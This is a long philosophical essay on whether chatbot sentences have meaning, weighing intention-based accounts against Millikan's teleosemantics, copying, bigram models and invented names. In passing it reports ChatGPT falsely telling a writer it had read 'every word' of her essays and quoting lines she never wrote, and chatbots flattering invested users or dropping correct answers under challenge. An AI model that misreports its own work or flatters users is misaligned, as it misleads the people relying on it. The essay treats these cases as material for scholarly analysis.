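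On this view, many other expressions depend on intention in the same way. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the comparison is with people in general. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" leaves open who was wearing whose glasses. A human speaker's intentions decide between the readings, but nothing does when a model without intentions produces the same sentences, so the view implies that the model has not said anything.

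"Canberra is the capital of Australia" is not obviously ambiguous, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye also need a more general argument. Marks on a page have no meaning of their own, and the same marks would mean something else in endlessly many possible languages. Conventions link marks to meanings, but different communities have different conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that an intention must determine which conventions govern each use of a word. They accept that speakers can't mean whatever they like. Sita could not use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto, because she would have no reason to expect Canadians to understand her.

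The intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat, and that a thought containing one of them leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think models lack even this. A model gives "bat" the same numerical code whether it appears in a zoology textbook or a cricket report. Its training concerns which pieces of text follow which, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about pieces of text. It also usually selects each piece partly at random, so it can give contradictory answers to the same question.

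The claim about codes is true only of the first step, because current models then describe each word in its context. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain how this separates the two English words spelled "racket". Training pushes the descriptions of some occurrences toward predicting "tennis" and "serve", and those of others toward predicting "din" and "banging". They cite evidence that models distinguish fine-grained word senses in this way. Something inside the model can therefore distinguish one "bat" from the other, though this does not establish that the model has a concept of bats, since the descriptions might concern only text.

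The random element in a model's output is even weaker evidence that the model lacks intentions. Developers can turn it off, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not say that a model had intentions just because it always gave its most probable answer. Their case therefore rests mainly on the claim that training gives a model information only about text, a claim that Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute.

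### Whether deference can replace intention

Mandelkern and Linzen proposed that the name "Peano", when a model uses it, can refer to Peano because the name has a history in a community to which the model may belong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him, but they hold that a speaker must at least intend, if only implicitly, to use the name as others do. They add that a general intention to speak the community's language would not settle which sense of "bat" a speaker meant.

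Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a case in which a speaker relies entirely on someone else's intention. Sita overhears somebody say that a bat is stuck in the window, but she can't tell which sense of "bat" is meant. Later she reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her word means whatever the first speaker intended, so she may not know what she has said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such uses are rare, but this one weakens their argument, because nothing in Sita's mind selects between the two meanings and only her link to the earlier speaker determines which one her word has. They can reply that Sita intends to defer to that speaker, whereas a model does not. The disagreement is then about whether only an intention could provide the link, and Koch thinks a model's design can also provide it.

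Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose an account that doesn't appeal to attitudes. On their view, a name used by a system can denote whatever was the main source of the information associated with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of what a model had learned about the name, then on this view a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer.

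This is a good objection to a theory that looks only for the main source, but not to every theory based on a word's history. The name in the chatbot's message presumably comes from the customer's record, and a different name there would have changed the message. In a similar case that Wheeler describes, he and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, to which their bank sends automatic messages for "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Wheeler attributes the reference to a purpose that the bank and its customers share, but the message also depends on a form that one of the two men filled in.

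### Why a chatbot's answers still seem meaningful

People learn a lot from chatbots' sentences, which is surprising if those sentences mean nothing. To explain this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose that readers give the sentences an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent English speaker produced them. Suppose somebody asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The reader assumes that "bat" stands for the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and obviously false. On this account, she chooses the interpretation from which she can expect to learn most, rather than discovering what the word means in the reply. She may gain knowledge this way, although nobody has told her anything.

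Choosing a helpful interpretation can't fully explain how people learn about bats from a chatbot, since interpreting ant trails charitably would teach them little about zoology. The chatbot is a better source because its replies depend on what people have written about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and compare the replies to smoke, which is good evidence of fire even though it doesn't have the function of informing anyone.

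Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view makes it harder to say what is wrong with a bad answer. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had not written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these replies false only because they make claims about her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that the replies are false only under the interpretation that readers pretend is correct. That position is consistent, but it implies that when a chatbot writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its sentence has not failed to do anything it was supposed to do.

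Lederman and Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful pages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the machine preserves the meaning of what she wrote. They deny that models do this, and they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its writing had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and produce the same text.

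Photocopiers also fail this test. A photocopier would produce the same page from either community's book, yet the page would still mean what the original meant, so a process can preserve meaning without responding to it. The more important difference between photocopiers and models is that models mostly compose new texts rather than repeat whole ones.

### Functions that come from design

Wheeler denies that training connects a model to human chains of communication, but he doesn't conclude that its sentences are meaningless. A thermostat's display of "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be true even though the thermostat intends nothing, because its makers designed it to state truths. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT is similar. Its designers wanted to build a system that gives true and relevant answers and succeeded, so in Millikan's terms, giving such answers is its proper function. He agrees that the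 training text must come from people who meant something by it.

This function belongs first to the whole system. Its sentences could get the function from the system, as a bee's dance gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. If a chatbot is supposed to inform people by producing sentences, each of those sentences is supposed to inform them. The sentence would then have a new function given to it by a company, rather than one inherited from English. But the designers built a system that uses a language people already had, and they did not decide that "Canberra" would name a city in Australia. Design may therefore explain why the chatbot's sentence is supposed to be true, but we still need the history of English to explain what would make it true.

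Stone and Stojnić doubt that designers' intentions can give a chatbot's sentences their meaning. Engineers who build a program to turn weather data into a written forecast decide how the data should become words. Nobody decides this for a chatbot, whose behavior comes from automatically adjusting a vast set of numbers. When ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" to Guinzburg, no designer had chosen the phrase or decided that it would refer to her essays. This is a strong point about meaning, but it doesn't refute Wheeler's claim about function, because people can make something for a purpose without knowing how it will achieve that purpose.

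*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, extends this idea to a system's inner parts. It proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, whatever task developers trained it on. A part of the system has the function of doing whatever it does that helps serve that purpose. For example, ancient Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but on this proposal the minerals had the function of forming them. Likewise, a state inside a chatbot could have the function of carrying information about Australia even if no engineer knew the state existed. The proposal suits researchers who study how a model performs its present tasks, and it still allows a part to malfunction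 or misrepresent. However, it makes functions depend heavily on users. The same state might be supposed to match the facts when a pupil asks about Australia, but not when a novelist uses the model to invent a country. Butlin would call many of these functions merely expedient.

### Whether companies intend their models to tell the truth

Wheeler assumes that ChatGPT's designers wanted true answers, and some of what developers have written supports this. Stone and Stojnić quote a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, who used human ratings to train OpenAI's models. Ouyang's team wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and explained honesty as not fabricating information or misleading the user, so truth was one of several stated aims.

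However, according to research that Stone and Stojnić cite, non-expert raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user. Many chatbots also praise work more highly when the user is invested in it, and often abandon correct answers when challenged. Stone and Stojnić think ChatGPT seems designed to keep people talking to it. In Guinzburg's conversation, for instance, it offered to write a letter she had not asked for. They infer this design from the chatbot's behavior, which could also be a side effect of training on ratings.

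In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks and colleagues take a very different view from Wheeler's. They argue that the overall activity of language models is best understood as bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, roughly talk produced without concern for whether it is true. A system could be indifferent to truth even if its designers were not, just as a thermostat doesn't care about the temperature even if its designers did. So their description could be correct without settling what the designers intended.

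A company that wants its chatbot to be helpful has a reason to want true answers to some questions, even if it doesn't value truth for its own sake. If it intends to help a pupil label a map, it must intend the answer to be true as a means of helping, because a false answer wouldn't help. This reasoning doesn't apply when a user wants a bedtime story, and it applies only weakly when a user wants reassurance about a poem. A company that aims to keep users engaged has less reason to want true answers, because a false answer can hold a user's attention as well as a true one until the user finds out it is false.

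On Butlin's account, an aim counts towards an artifact's proper function only if it shaped the artifact, and a company's declared aim may have had little effect on its product. If a company rejects versions of a model because they fabricate facts, the aim of telling the truth has helped to shape the model. If it says that it values honesty but releases whichever version people like best, the case that this aim shaped the model is much weaker. Two companies' chatbots could therefore produce the same sentence about Canberra even though only one was designed to tell the truth. On the lineage view, the sentence would have the same function in both cases, provided that both chatbots continue the same human practice.

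### Whether each use of a word needs an intention

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains, many philosophers read Grice as holding that what a sentence means depends on what particular speakers intend on particular occasions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets out Grice's conditions for a speaker to mean something by an utterance:

1. The speaker intends an audience to form a certain belief or respond in some other way.
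2. The speaker intends the audience to recognise this intention.
3. The speaker intends this recognition to be part of the reason the audience responds.

Someone who shouts "Fire!" to get people out of a theatre normally meets these conditions, but someone who shouts it because of a nervous tic does not, even if everybody leaves. Leighton objects that much ordinary language would fail this test. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" probably has no intentions about how other people will recognise her intentions. This is a good reason not to require every speaker to meet Grice's conditions. But the objection doesn't apply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's implicit intentions, which a two-year-old could easily have.

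Millikan disagrees with Grice more deeply, because she thinks understanding speech is like perceiving things. On her view, rain has one sound on a roof, another on snow, and another when it reaches us through the words "It's raining!" In each case the hearer learns about the rain, and someone who hears the words doesn't normally have to work out what the speaker intended. Millikan grants that people can stop themselves from automatically believing what they hear, and sees this as the truth in Grice's theory. Pierre Jacob thinks her approach is a powerful way to explain why conventional signs keep spreading, but thinks it needs to be combined with an account of the psychology of speakers and hearers. In *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions* (2020), Devitt also denies that intentions to refer determine what speakers refer to.

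Millikan still has to explain how Sita's "bat" could mean the animal when her audience took it to mean a cricket bat. Millikan's theory can appeal to lineage here, as it does with the English "die" and the German "die". Sita said "bat" because she had learned to use the word for the animal. If English speakers had called those animals "flittermice", she would have said "flittermouse", whatever cricketers called their equipment. So her word belongs to the family of words for the animal, and what she said is false, which is the verdict Hattiangadi and Schoubye wanted. A thought about the animal connects Sita's word to that family, but Millikan's definition of copying doesn't require a thought to make the connection.

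The same test works for the chatbot's reply about flying mammals. If people had always written "flittermouse" for the animal and "bat" only for the equipment, the reply would almost certainly have contained "flittermouse". If a model's words continue human lineages at all, lineage can usually settle which word it has used. It might not do so when a sentence draws equally on two words with the same spelling, but people's puns do that too.

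The philosopher Emma Borg separates two ways in which meaning might depend on intentions. Marks shaped like "apple" would mean nothing in a world where nobody had ever used marks to communicate, so people with intentions had to exist for the word to get its meaning. That doesn't mean every later use needs an intention, because a convention can continue once people have established it. Stone and Stojnić make a comparison with chess, where a computer's moves are real moves although the computer doesn't intend to follow the rules.

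Borg's distinction doesn't fully answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who say that something must determine which convention applies to each use of a word. A chess program plays one game with one set of rules, but "boot" is used differently in London and Toronto. Here too, lineage could determine the convention instead of intention, because a use of "boot" may depend on earlier British uses or earlier Canadian ones.

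### Slips of the tongue

Cases in which speakers say something other than what they intend test this view more directly. Stone and Stojnić imagine a trivia contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by mistake. The contestant would lose points, because the sentence is false. If a word had its meaning only when the speaker intended to use it, "rats" would mean nothing here, since the contestant never intended to use it.

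Stone and Stojnić base their alternative on psychological models of how people produce speech. The thought of a cat activates the stored word "cat" and, less strongly, related words such as "dog". Normally the most active word is the right one, but sometimes a related word is more active and the speaker says it instead. They hold that the speaker has used whichever word the process selected, and that this word keeps the meaning it has in the language. It is the same word that other people use because a chain of learning connects it to the word's first use. They argue that models also learn words from human examples and select them by spreading activity through a network, so their output consists of English words with their usual meanings. They explicitly leave open whether a chatbot itself asserts or means anything.

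In another of their examples, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm," which was intended for the doctor's child. The nurse gives a patient a test at 4pm and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The doctor did not intend to instruct the nurse, but it would be strange to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning.

These examples are convincing evidence that what a word means on an occasion can differ from what the speaker intended. They are less decisive about a system with no intentions, because the contestant was still trying to speak English and answer a question, and the doctor did intend the message for somebody. A defender of intentions could say that slips are meaningful only because they occur during intentional speech. Sleep talking is closer to a model's case. If a sleeping geography teacher mumbles "Canberra is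 the capital of Australia", most people would probably say that the sentence is English and true, although the teacher has not told anybody anything.

This makes it plausible that a model's words can have meaning without an intention behind each use, but a truth-directed function may require more. Origgi and Sperber hold that words have the function of giving hearers evidence of what a speaker means. If a chatbot means nothing, its words could have this function but couldn't perform it, and a pupil who learned from them would be learning in some other way. On Millikan's account of the indicative, the chatbot's sentence can still perform its function by giving the pupil a true belief, whether or not anybody means anything by it.

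## Whether generating text from learned statistics counts as copying

A chatbot writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" by computing a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picking one, and repeating this until it has finished. It does not find an earlier sentence and transcribe it. If this process isn't copying in Millikan's sense, the chatbot's words do not descend from human words and cannot inherit their functions. Even if it is copying, how much of the sentence it copies still matters, because a string of inherited words might not have the function of a statement.

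### Dependence on the training text

On Millikan's definition, a copy shares a feature with its original because of a law under which a different original would have led to a different copy. A chatbot spells "Canberra" the way earlier writers did because training raises the probability of whatever they wrote. If people had always written "Canberry", the chatbot would write "Canberry" too.

But hardly any single use of the name makes this kind of difference. Suppose a million training passages name the city and one of them has "Canberry". A model that matched these proportions would give "Canberry" a probability of one in a million. If all the passages had "Canberry", the model would write it almost every time. So the chatbot's word depends on a large group of earlier uses, not on any particular one. The same is often true of people. A child who hears a name from fifty speakers will not say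 it differently because one of them mumbled. Millikan states the condition for a group of earlier acts in her essay on Strawson.

Chatbots usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so the same question might lead to "Canberra" one time and "Sydney" another. Either word could still be a copy. Someone who opens an atlas at random and writes down the first name on the page has copied that name.

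A language model's output copies a feature of its training text only if a change in that feature would have led to a matching change in the output. Dependence on the text is not enough. If developers removed every passage about Australia from the training text, a chatbot might reply that it didn't know the country's capital. That reply would depend on the training text without matching anything in it about Australia.

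Wheeler compares training to counting how often a word occurs, and concludes that it doesn't connect a model to what the writers meant. But a process can copy words without responding to their meaning. As Lederman and Mahowald point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a photocopier responds to the ink on a page, and it reproduces words because the pages it produces reliably have the same words as the originals. A model could likewise copy words by responding to statistics, provided that its words match the originals.

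### Words, patterns and whole sentences

Individual words pass Millikan's test most easily, and even an imperfect copy can count. Millikan (2021) says in *Biofunctions* that a mispronounced word may still have the function of the lineage it comes from, even if nobody understands it. So if a chatbot misspelled Australia's capital as "Canbera", the word would be a poor copy of "Canberra" with the same function. If it gave the capital as "Sydney", the answer would be false even if every word in it were a perfect copy, because "Sydney" is the name of a different city.

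Grammatical patterns also count as copied. Millikan holds that people can copy relationships between things as well as shapes. For example, people who play chess by post copy the game without copying any board or pieces. The pattern "X is the capital of Y" is a relationship between words, and chatbots would put the verb last if English speakers had always done so. Questions and answers are related in a similar way. People who ask for the capital of Australia get a different answer from people who ask for the capital of Austria, and chatbots reproduce this pattern too.

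It is less clear whether a chatbot copies the whole sentence about Canberra. People have written that sentence many times, and if they had always preferred "Australia's capital is Canberra", the chatbot would probably have produced that instead. But a large model could probably have put the sentence together from phrases such as "Canberra, the Australian capital" even if nobody had written those six words in that order. In that case, the chatbot would have copied all the parts of the sentence but not the whole.

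If two pupils ask a chatbot the same question and get the same answer, neither answer is a copy of the other, because changing one would not have changed the other. *Meaning naturalised*, a 2019 lecture handout on Millikan, makes this point about mass-produced goods, which are copies of a prototype, not of one another. Most of a chatbot's sentences are therefore never copied. The exceptions are those that people repeat or that developers use to train another model, which would then copy human words with one more step in between.

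### Whether the network needs a function of its own

Copying is enough to place an item in a first-order reproductively established family, whether or not the copier has any function. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a page of a biography blowing into a malfunctioning photocopier, which accidentally copies it. They think the words on the new page still refer to the biography's subject. Similarly, if a chatbot's words and grammatical patterns are copies, they belong to the same families as the human originals, regardless of what the network is for.

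Members of higher-order families, such as hearts, belong together because of what produced them. If human statements formed a family only in this way, as correctly formed bee dances do, a chatbot's statement would not belong to it just because it resembled a human one. The network that produced it is neither a human capacity for speech nor a copy of one.

Chatbots' answers might form a higher-order family of their own, with the function of informing people. A company runs copies of the same trained network on many machines, and it keeps a network in use partly because people find its answers helpful. These copies form a first-order family, and their answers could form a higher-order one if the copies are supposed to produce true answers. But the answers' function would then come from the short history of chatbots, not from centuries of English. The argument for inheritance is therefore stronger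 if it relies on copied words and patterns, which don't need a producer with the right function.

### From an ant's track to an accidental duplicate

The table applies Millikan's conditions to six ways in which the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" might come about.

| Source of the sentence | Is it a copy? | Does the words' function help explain it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
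| An ant's track in sand | No | No | The marks have no function |
| A parrot | Yes, of its owner's sounds | Yes, but only because it explains why the owner had the sentence to teach | The sentence can keep its function, though the parrot informs nobody on purpose |
| A photocopier | Yes, of the whole page | Yes, but only because it explains why there was a page to copy | The sentence keeps its function |
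| A model that predicts each word from the previous one | The words and neighbouring pairs are copies | Yes, slightly, through how often words occur together | The words have functions, but the sentence as a whole may not |
| A large language model | The words, the grammar and the link between city and country are copies | Yes, through how people have used the words in many settings | The sentence can have the function of a statement |
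| An accidental duplicate of a large model | No, except for words it takes from the user's question | No, except for those words | "Canberra" has no function |

The parrot and photocopier examples are a problem for Grindrod's version of the argument. He holds that a token is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why that token appears. When the page blows into the photocopier, the function of "Canberra" explains why somebody originally wrote the name, but not why the machine copied it. Yet the new page still seems to be about Canberra. Millikan's definition allows this, because a word's past successes can help to explain a new token by explaining why the word spread. Grindrod's argument is about what it takes to use a word, and his condition is more plausible as an account of that than of what it takes for a word to have a function.

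On the more lenient condition, a parrot's sentence can have a truth-directed function, which many people will find odd. A defender of inheritance can reply that the sentence resembles a photocopied one, which is supposed to be true even though the photocopier isn't telling anybody anything. This reply is consistent, but it makes the inherited function less impressive, since a chatbot's sentence could have it even if the chatbot did no more than a parrot. Large models do copy more than a parrot, which may say its sentence whatever anyone asks. They also reproduce the pattern that connects such sentences with questions about Australia.

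Millikan discusses an accidental double of a living person. *On Swampkinds* (2014) quotes a 1987 passage in which the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines such a double of himself, the Swampman, and denies that it means anything by the sounds it makes, because it has never learned what any word means. Wheeler applies the same idea to language models in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* He thinks a duplicate of a model would not be producing truths if it came about by accident, without training on anything people had written.

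Millikan's test supports most of this conclusion. The duplicate's numbers would have been the same if English speakers had called the city "Canberry", so its "Canberra" is no more a copy than the ant's track is. But the duplicate does copy some words from the user's question. If a pupil asks, "What is the capital of Australia?", the answer contains "capital" and "Australia" partly because the question does. If the pupil had asked about Austria, the answer would have contained "Austria". These copied words belong to human lineages but "Canberra" does not, so the answer would combine real English words with a string of letters that only looks like a name.

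By contrast, when a company copies a model's file from one machine to another, the new file has the same numbers because the original does, so the copy's words have the same lineage as the original's.

### The two-word model

Grindrod contrasts large models with a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it. He argues that a word's function helps explain why a large model produces it, but not why a bigram model does. When predicting a word in the Canberra sentence, a bigram model ignores everything before the preceding word.

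Suppose that in some training text "is" follows "Canberra" 20% of the time, "the" follows "is" 10% of the time, "capital" follows "the" 0.1% of the time, "of" follows "capital" 40% of the time, and "Australia" follows "of" 0.2% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Starting from "Canberra", a bigram model completes the sentence with a probability of:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.000000016

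This is about one in 60 million. If "France" follows "of" 0.4% of the time, the model is twice as likely to write that Canberra is the capital of France, because it has no record of the city when it picks the country.

Suppose that all the writers had named Sydney as Australia's capital instead. "Australia" would have followed "of" just as often, so a bigram model that had reached "Canberra is the capital of" would have been just as likely to add "Australia". A large model would have named Sydney as the capital. The bigram model therefore copies words and neighbouring pairs of words, but not the link between the city and the country. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about "Shakespeare wrote plays". In a bigram model, only "wrote" connects "plays" with "Shakespeare", and they doubt that longer sentences from such a model mean anything as wholes.

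Still, the function of words plays some part in explaining a bigram model's output. If "Canberra" had been the name of a river, people would have written "Canberra flows" more often, and the model would have generated it more often too. A name's function affects which words appear next to it, and the model reproduces those effects.

One might doubt that a word's function ever explains a single token. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, describes a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober draws about natural selection. If tigers without stripes starved because their prey could see them coming, selection explains why most tigers have stripes. But Sober denies that it explains why any particular tiger has them, since that tiger has stripes because its ancestors did. Matthen and Millikan both disagree with Sober. Millikan argues that a trait that helped an animal's ancestors survive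 also helps explain why the animal exists.

If Sober is right, a word's usefulness might explain why the word is common without explaining why a particular person said it. But language models learn from how often words occur in different settings, so a word's usefulness would help explain a model's output even on Sober's view. This applies to bigram models as well as large ones.

The two models therefore differ mostly in degree, but not only in how many previous words they take into account. A model that chose each word by looking up the previous thousand words in its training text would, as Lederman and Mahowald note, copy passages. Like a photocopier, it would not be sensitive to why people wrote them. A large model can also extend a pattern to new cases, for example by answering a question about Canberra in wording that nobody has used before. For any one pattern, however, the difference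 can be all or nothing. The bigram model, for example, doesn't reproduce the link between Canberra and Australia at all.

### Sentences that nobody has written before

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Canberra's smallest library lends umbrellas to beekeepers." Probably nobody has written this before, so the sentence as a whole has no lineage. But its words and the indicative mood do, and on Millikan's theory, each has its own function.

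These separate functions can combine into a new one, much as the chameleon's skin acquires a specific function from the leaf underneath. Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, also gives the example of a copying machine, which can have the function of producing a drawing that no such machine has copied before. Similarly, the indicative mood has the general function of giving hearers a true belief about whatever the rest of the sentence describes. When it is combined with these words, its specific function is to give them a true belief that the library lends umbrellas to beekeepers.

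The words must not have come together by luck, though. Lederman and Mahowald illustrate this with a model even simpler than the bigram model. It copies out single words picked at random from human writing. Each word keeps its meaning, but the result is nearly always gibberish. They think that if the model happened to produce a sentence that looked sensible, the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like words formed in sand by the wind.

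Lederman and Mahowald aim to defend the view that language models resemble printing presses, which have no beliefs or intentions and transmit what people have written. On this view, a model's text can have only "derivative" meaning, which depends on the meaning of something a person wrote. Derivative meaning differs from Millikan's derived function. On her theory, a photocopied word has its function directly, as a member of its family. Printing presses reproduce existing text, but language models can produce new text, so Lederman and Mahowald need to explain how new text could have derivative meaning.

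They describe a program that takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program copied the name from one place and the sentence structure from another. However, copying grammar isn't always enough to produce a meaningful sentence. For example, "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense.

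Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that models pass on intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible, in their sense, if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. They suggest a rough test, which is that a model should reliably produce intelligible text if its training text was intelligible, and unintelligible text if it was not. Large models seem to pass, since they nearly always produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. This test is very close to Millikan's condition for copying, with intelligibility as the copied feature.

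Recombining parts of old sentences preserves intelligibility more reliably than truth. The name-swapping program can turn a true sentence into a false one that is just as easy to understand. On Millikan's theory, "Plato was born in 1564" would still have the function of giving readers a true belief, because the program copied its words and its grammatical mood. A new sentence can therefore inherit a truth-directed function from its parts even if the process that combined them has no tendency to produce truths.

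### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald find that names a model makes up pose a harder problem. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But nobody had used it for him in the training text, so the name can't have inherited that reference from earlier uses. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist before the model drew them.

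People's intentions might give such names their reference in other ways, but Lederman and Mahowald doubt each explanation:

- The people who rated the model's answers might have supplied the intentions. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such ratings could do the task too.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
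- The person who wrote the request might have intended the name to refer to whoever fitted the description. But a random process could have produced the same request.
- Readers' interpretations might fix the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising explanation, but think it makes meaning too easy to come by. If a frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain", and made it only on nights before rain, people could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

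If models had intentions of their own, they could introduce names just as people do. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names provide some evidence that models have such attitudes. They also have some sympathy for the more cautious response that most of a model's text is meaningful but its invented names do not refer to anything.

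Millikan's theory suggests another explanation, because introducing a name is a practice that people copy. Parents who give a baby a name that nobody in the family has had before are still copying the practice of naming. If a model writes "I'll call the roof Dora" under a picture of a roof, it reproduces a form of words whose function is to let people use a new name for the thing just mentioned. "Dora" would then have the function of directing readers to that roof, even though no earlier "Dora" did.

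This explanation works less well for "Marion Starlight", because the model's output never mentioned the person the name stood for. Most of the output also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. If a person playing this game had chosen Robespierre, that choice would settle whom the name stood for. A state inside the model might have singled out Robespierre in a similar way. Without such a state, the name may not have referred to either man.

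## Whether a function of words passes to states inside the model

A chatbot's sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" may inherit the function of giving readers a true belief. But a belief of the chatbot's own would have to be a state of the model, and the sentence could inherit its function without the model having any such state. So a teleosemanticist who thinks the chatbot believes something about Canberra still has to find a truth-directed function inside the model.

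### The photocopier's job

When a geography teacher photocopies a worksheet, each copy is supposed to inform the pupil who reads it. The photocopier's function is to make pages that match the original. If the worksheet contains the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a working photocopier reproduces the mistake, and one that printed "Canberra" instead would be malfunctioning. A pattern of electric charge on a drum inside the machine helps to produce the page. That pattern is supposed to match the ink on the worksheet, and it has no function that concerns Australia.

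In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald suggest that an agent may need beliefs and desires to refer to something, but that a machine without them, such as a photocopier, can still produce words that refer. The same seems to hold for functions. A device can produce sentences that are supposed to be true even if nothing inside it is supposed to match the facts.

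The comparison with photocopiers doesn't show that models lack beliefs. A medieval scribe who believed every word of a report could have produced the same copy as a scribe who couldn't read. A speaker can also have beliefs even if their words mean nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who sounds out French sentences without knowing any French. It is debatable whether the person's sentences mean anything, but the person certainly has beliefs.

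On Millikan's definition of copying, a model's inner state could be a copy of a human belief only if the two shared a feature. If Australia's capital had been Sydney, writers would have had a different belief and the model would have had different internal numbers, but those numbers need not resemble anything in a writer's brain. The obvious feature for them to share with the belief is being about Canberra, but we can't assume they are about Canberra, because that is what we are trying to find out.

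### Two assessments of a false answer

Suppose again that 60% of careless essays name Sydney as Australia's capital and the rest name Canberra. Given the opening of such an essay, a model with only pre-training gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and continues with it. If the resulting sentence has inherited the function of the indicative, it is supposed to give the reader a true belief, which it can't do because it is false. The network has still done what pre-training selected it to do. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* points out that pre-training doesn't select against a likely continuation for being false.

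The sentence and the network can succeed or fail independently, as these four cases show.

| What happens | Can the sentence give the reader a true belief? | Has the network predicted well? |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives Sydney 0.6, and the model writes "Sydney" | No | Yes |
| The network gives Sydney 0.6, and the model writes "Canberra" | Yes | Yes |
| A fault raises Canberra to 0.99, and the model writes "Canberra" | Yes | No |
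| A fault raises Sydney to 0.99, and the model writes "Sydney" | No | No |

The second case is possible because models usually pick words partly at random. Even when continuing the text of an atlas, a model that correctly gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 would write something else about once in a hundred times. In the third case, a fault in the network happens to make a true answer more likely, as a speck of dust on a photocopier's glass might turn a wrong date into the right one.

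A liar's sentence also has two conflicting functions, but the liar wants someone to believe something false. A network that only predicts text may have no aim regarding its reader, so its false sentence need not be deceptive.

Post-training can change what counts as success for the network. If developers rewarded true answers to questions like the pupil's, a chatbot that answers "Sydney" has failed in both respects. If they mostly rewarded agreement, a chatbot that agrees with a pupil who suggests Sydney may still be doing what training selected it to do. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, analyses such flattery as a mismatch of targets, in which the system accurately tracks what raters approve of but readers judge its statements by the facts.

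We therefore can't tell from the false sentence alone whether anything has gone wrong inside the model. Millière and Buckner describe a way to investigate, using grammar as their example. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers can check whether the internal state that normally tracks grammatical number has the value "plural". If it does, they can change it to "singular". If the verb then becomes singular, the mistaken state probably caused the error.

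The test works only once we have a theory of what the state is supposed to match. Applied to the essay, the test might find the state that led to "Sydney", but it could not show whether that state was supposed to match Australia or what careless writers say about Australia.

### Concepts learned from other people's words

People acquire concepts and beliefs through words, often about things they will never see, while a photocopier only reproduces the words. Butlin argues that chatbots could come to share human concepts through words, as people do. He relies on social externalism, the view that what a person's concept is about depends partly on what words mean in that person's community. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis because he shares the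 word with people who know more.

On one account of how this works, which goes back to Burge and Putnam, people who know little about a subject defer to experts. They would change how they use a word if someone who knew better corrected them. Butlin thinks a chatbot could do this. He imagines a medical chatbot that calls a mark from a marker pen a "tattoo" and changes its use of the word when the patient corrects it.

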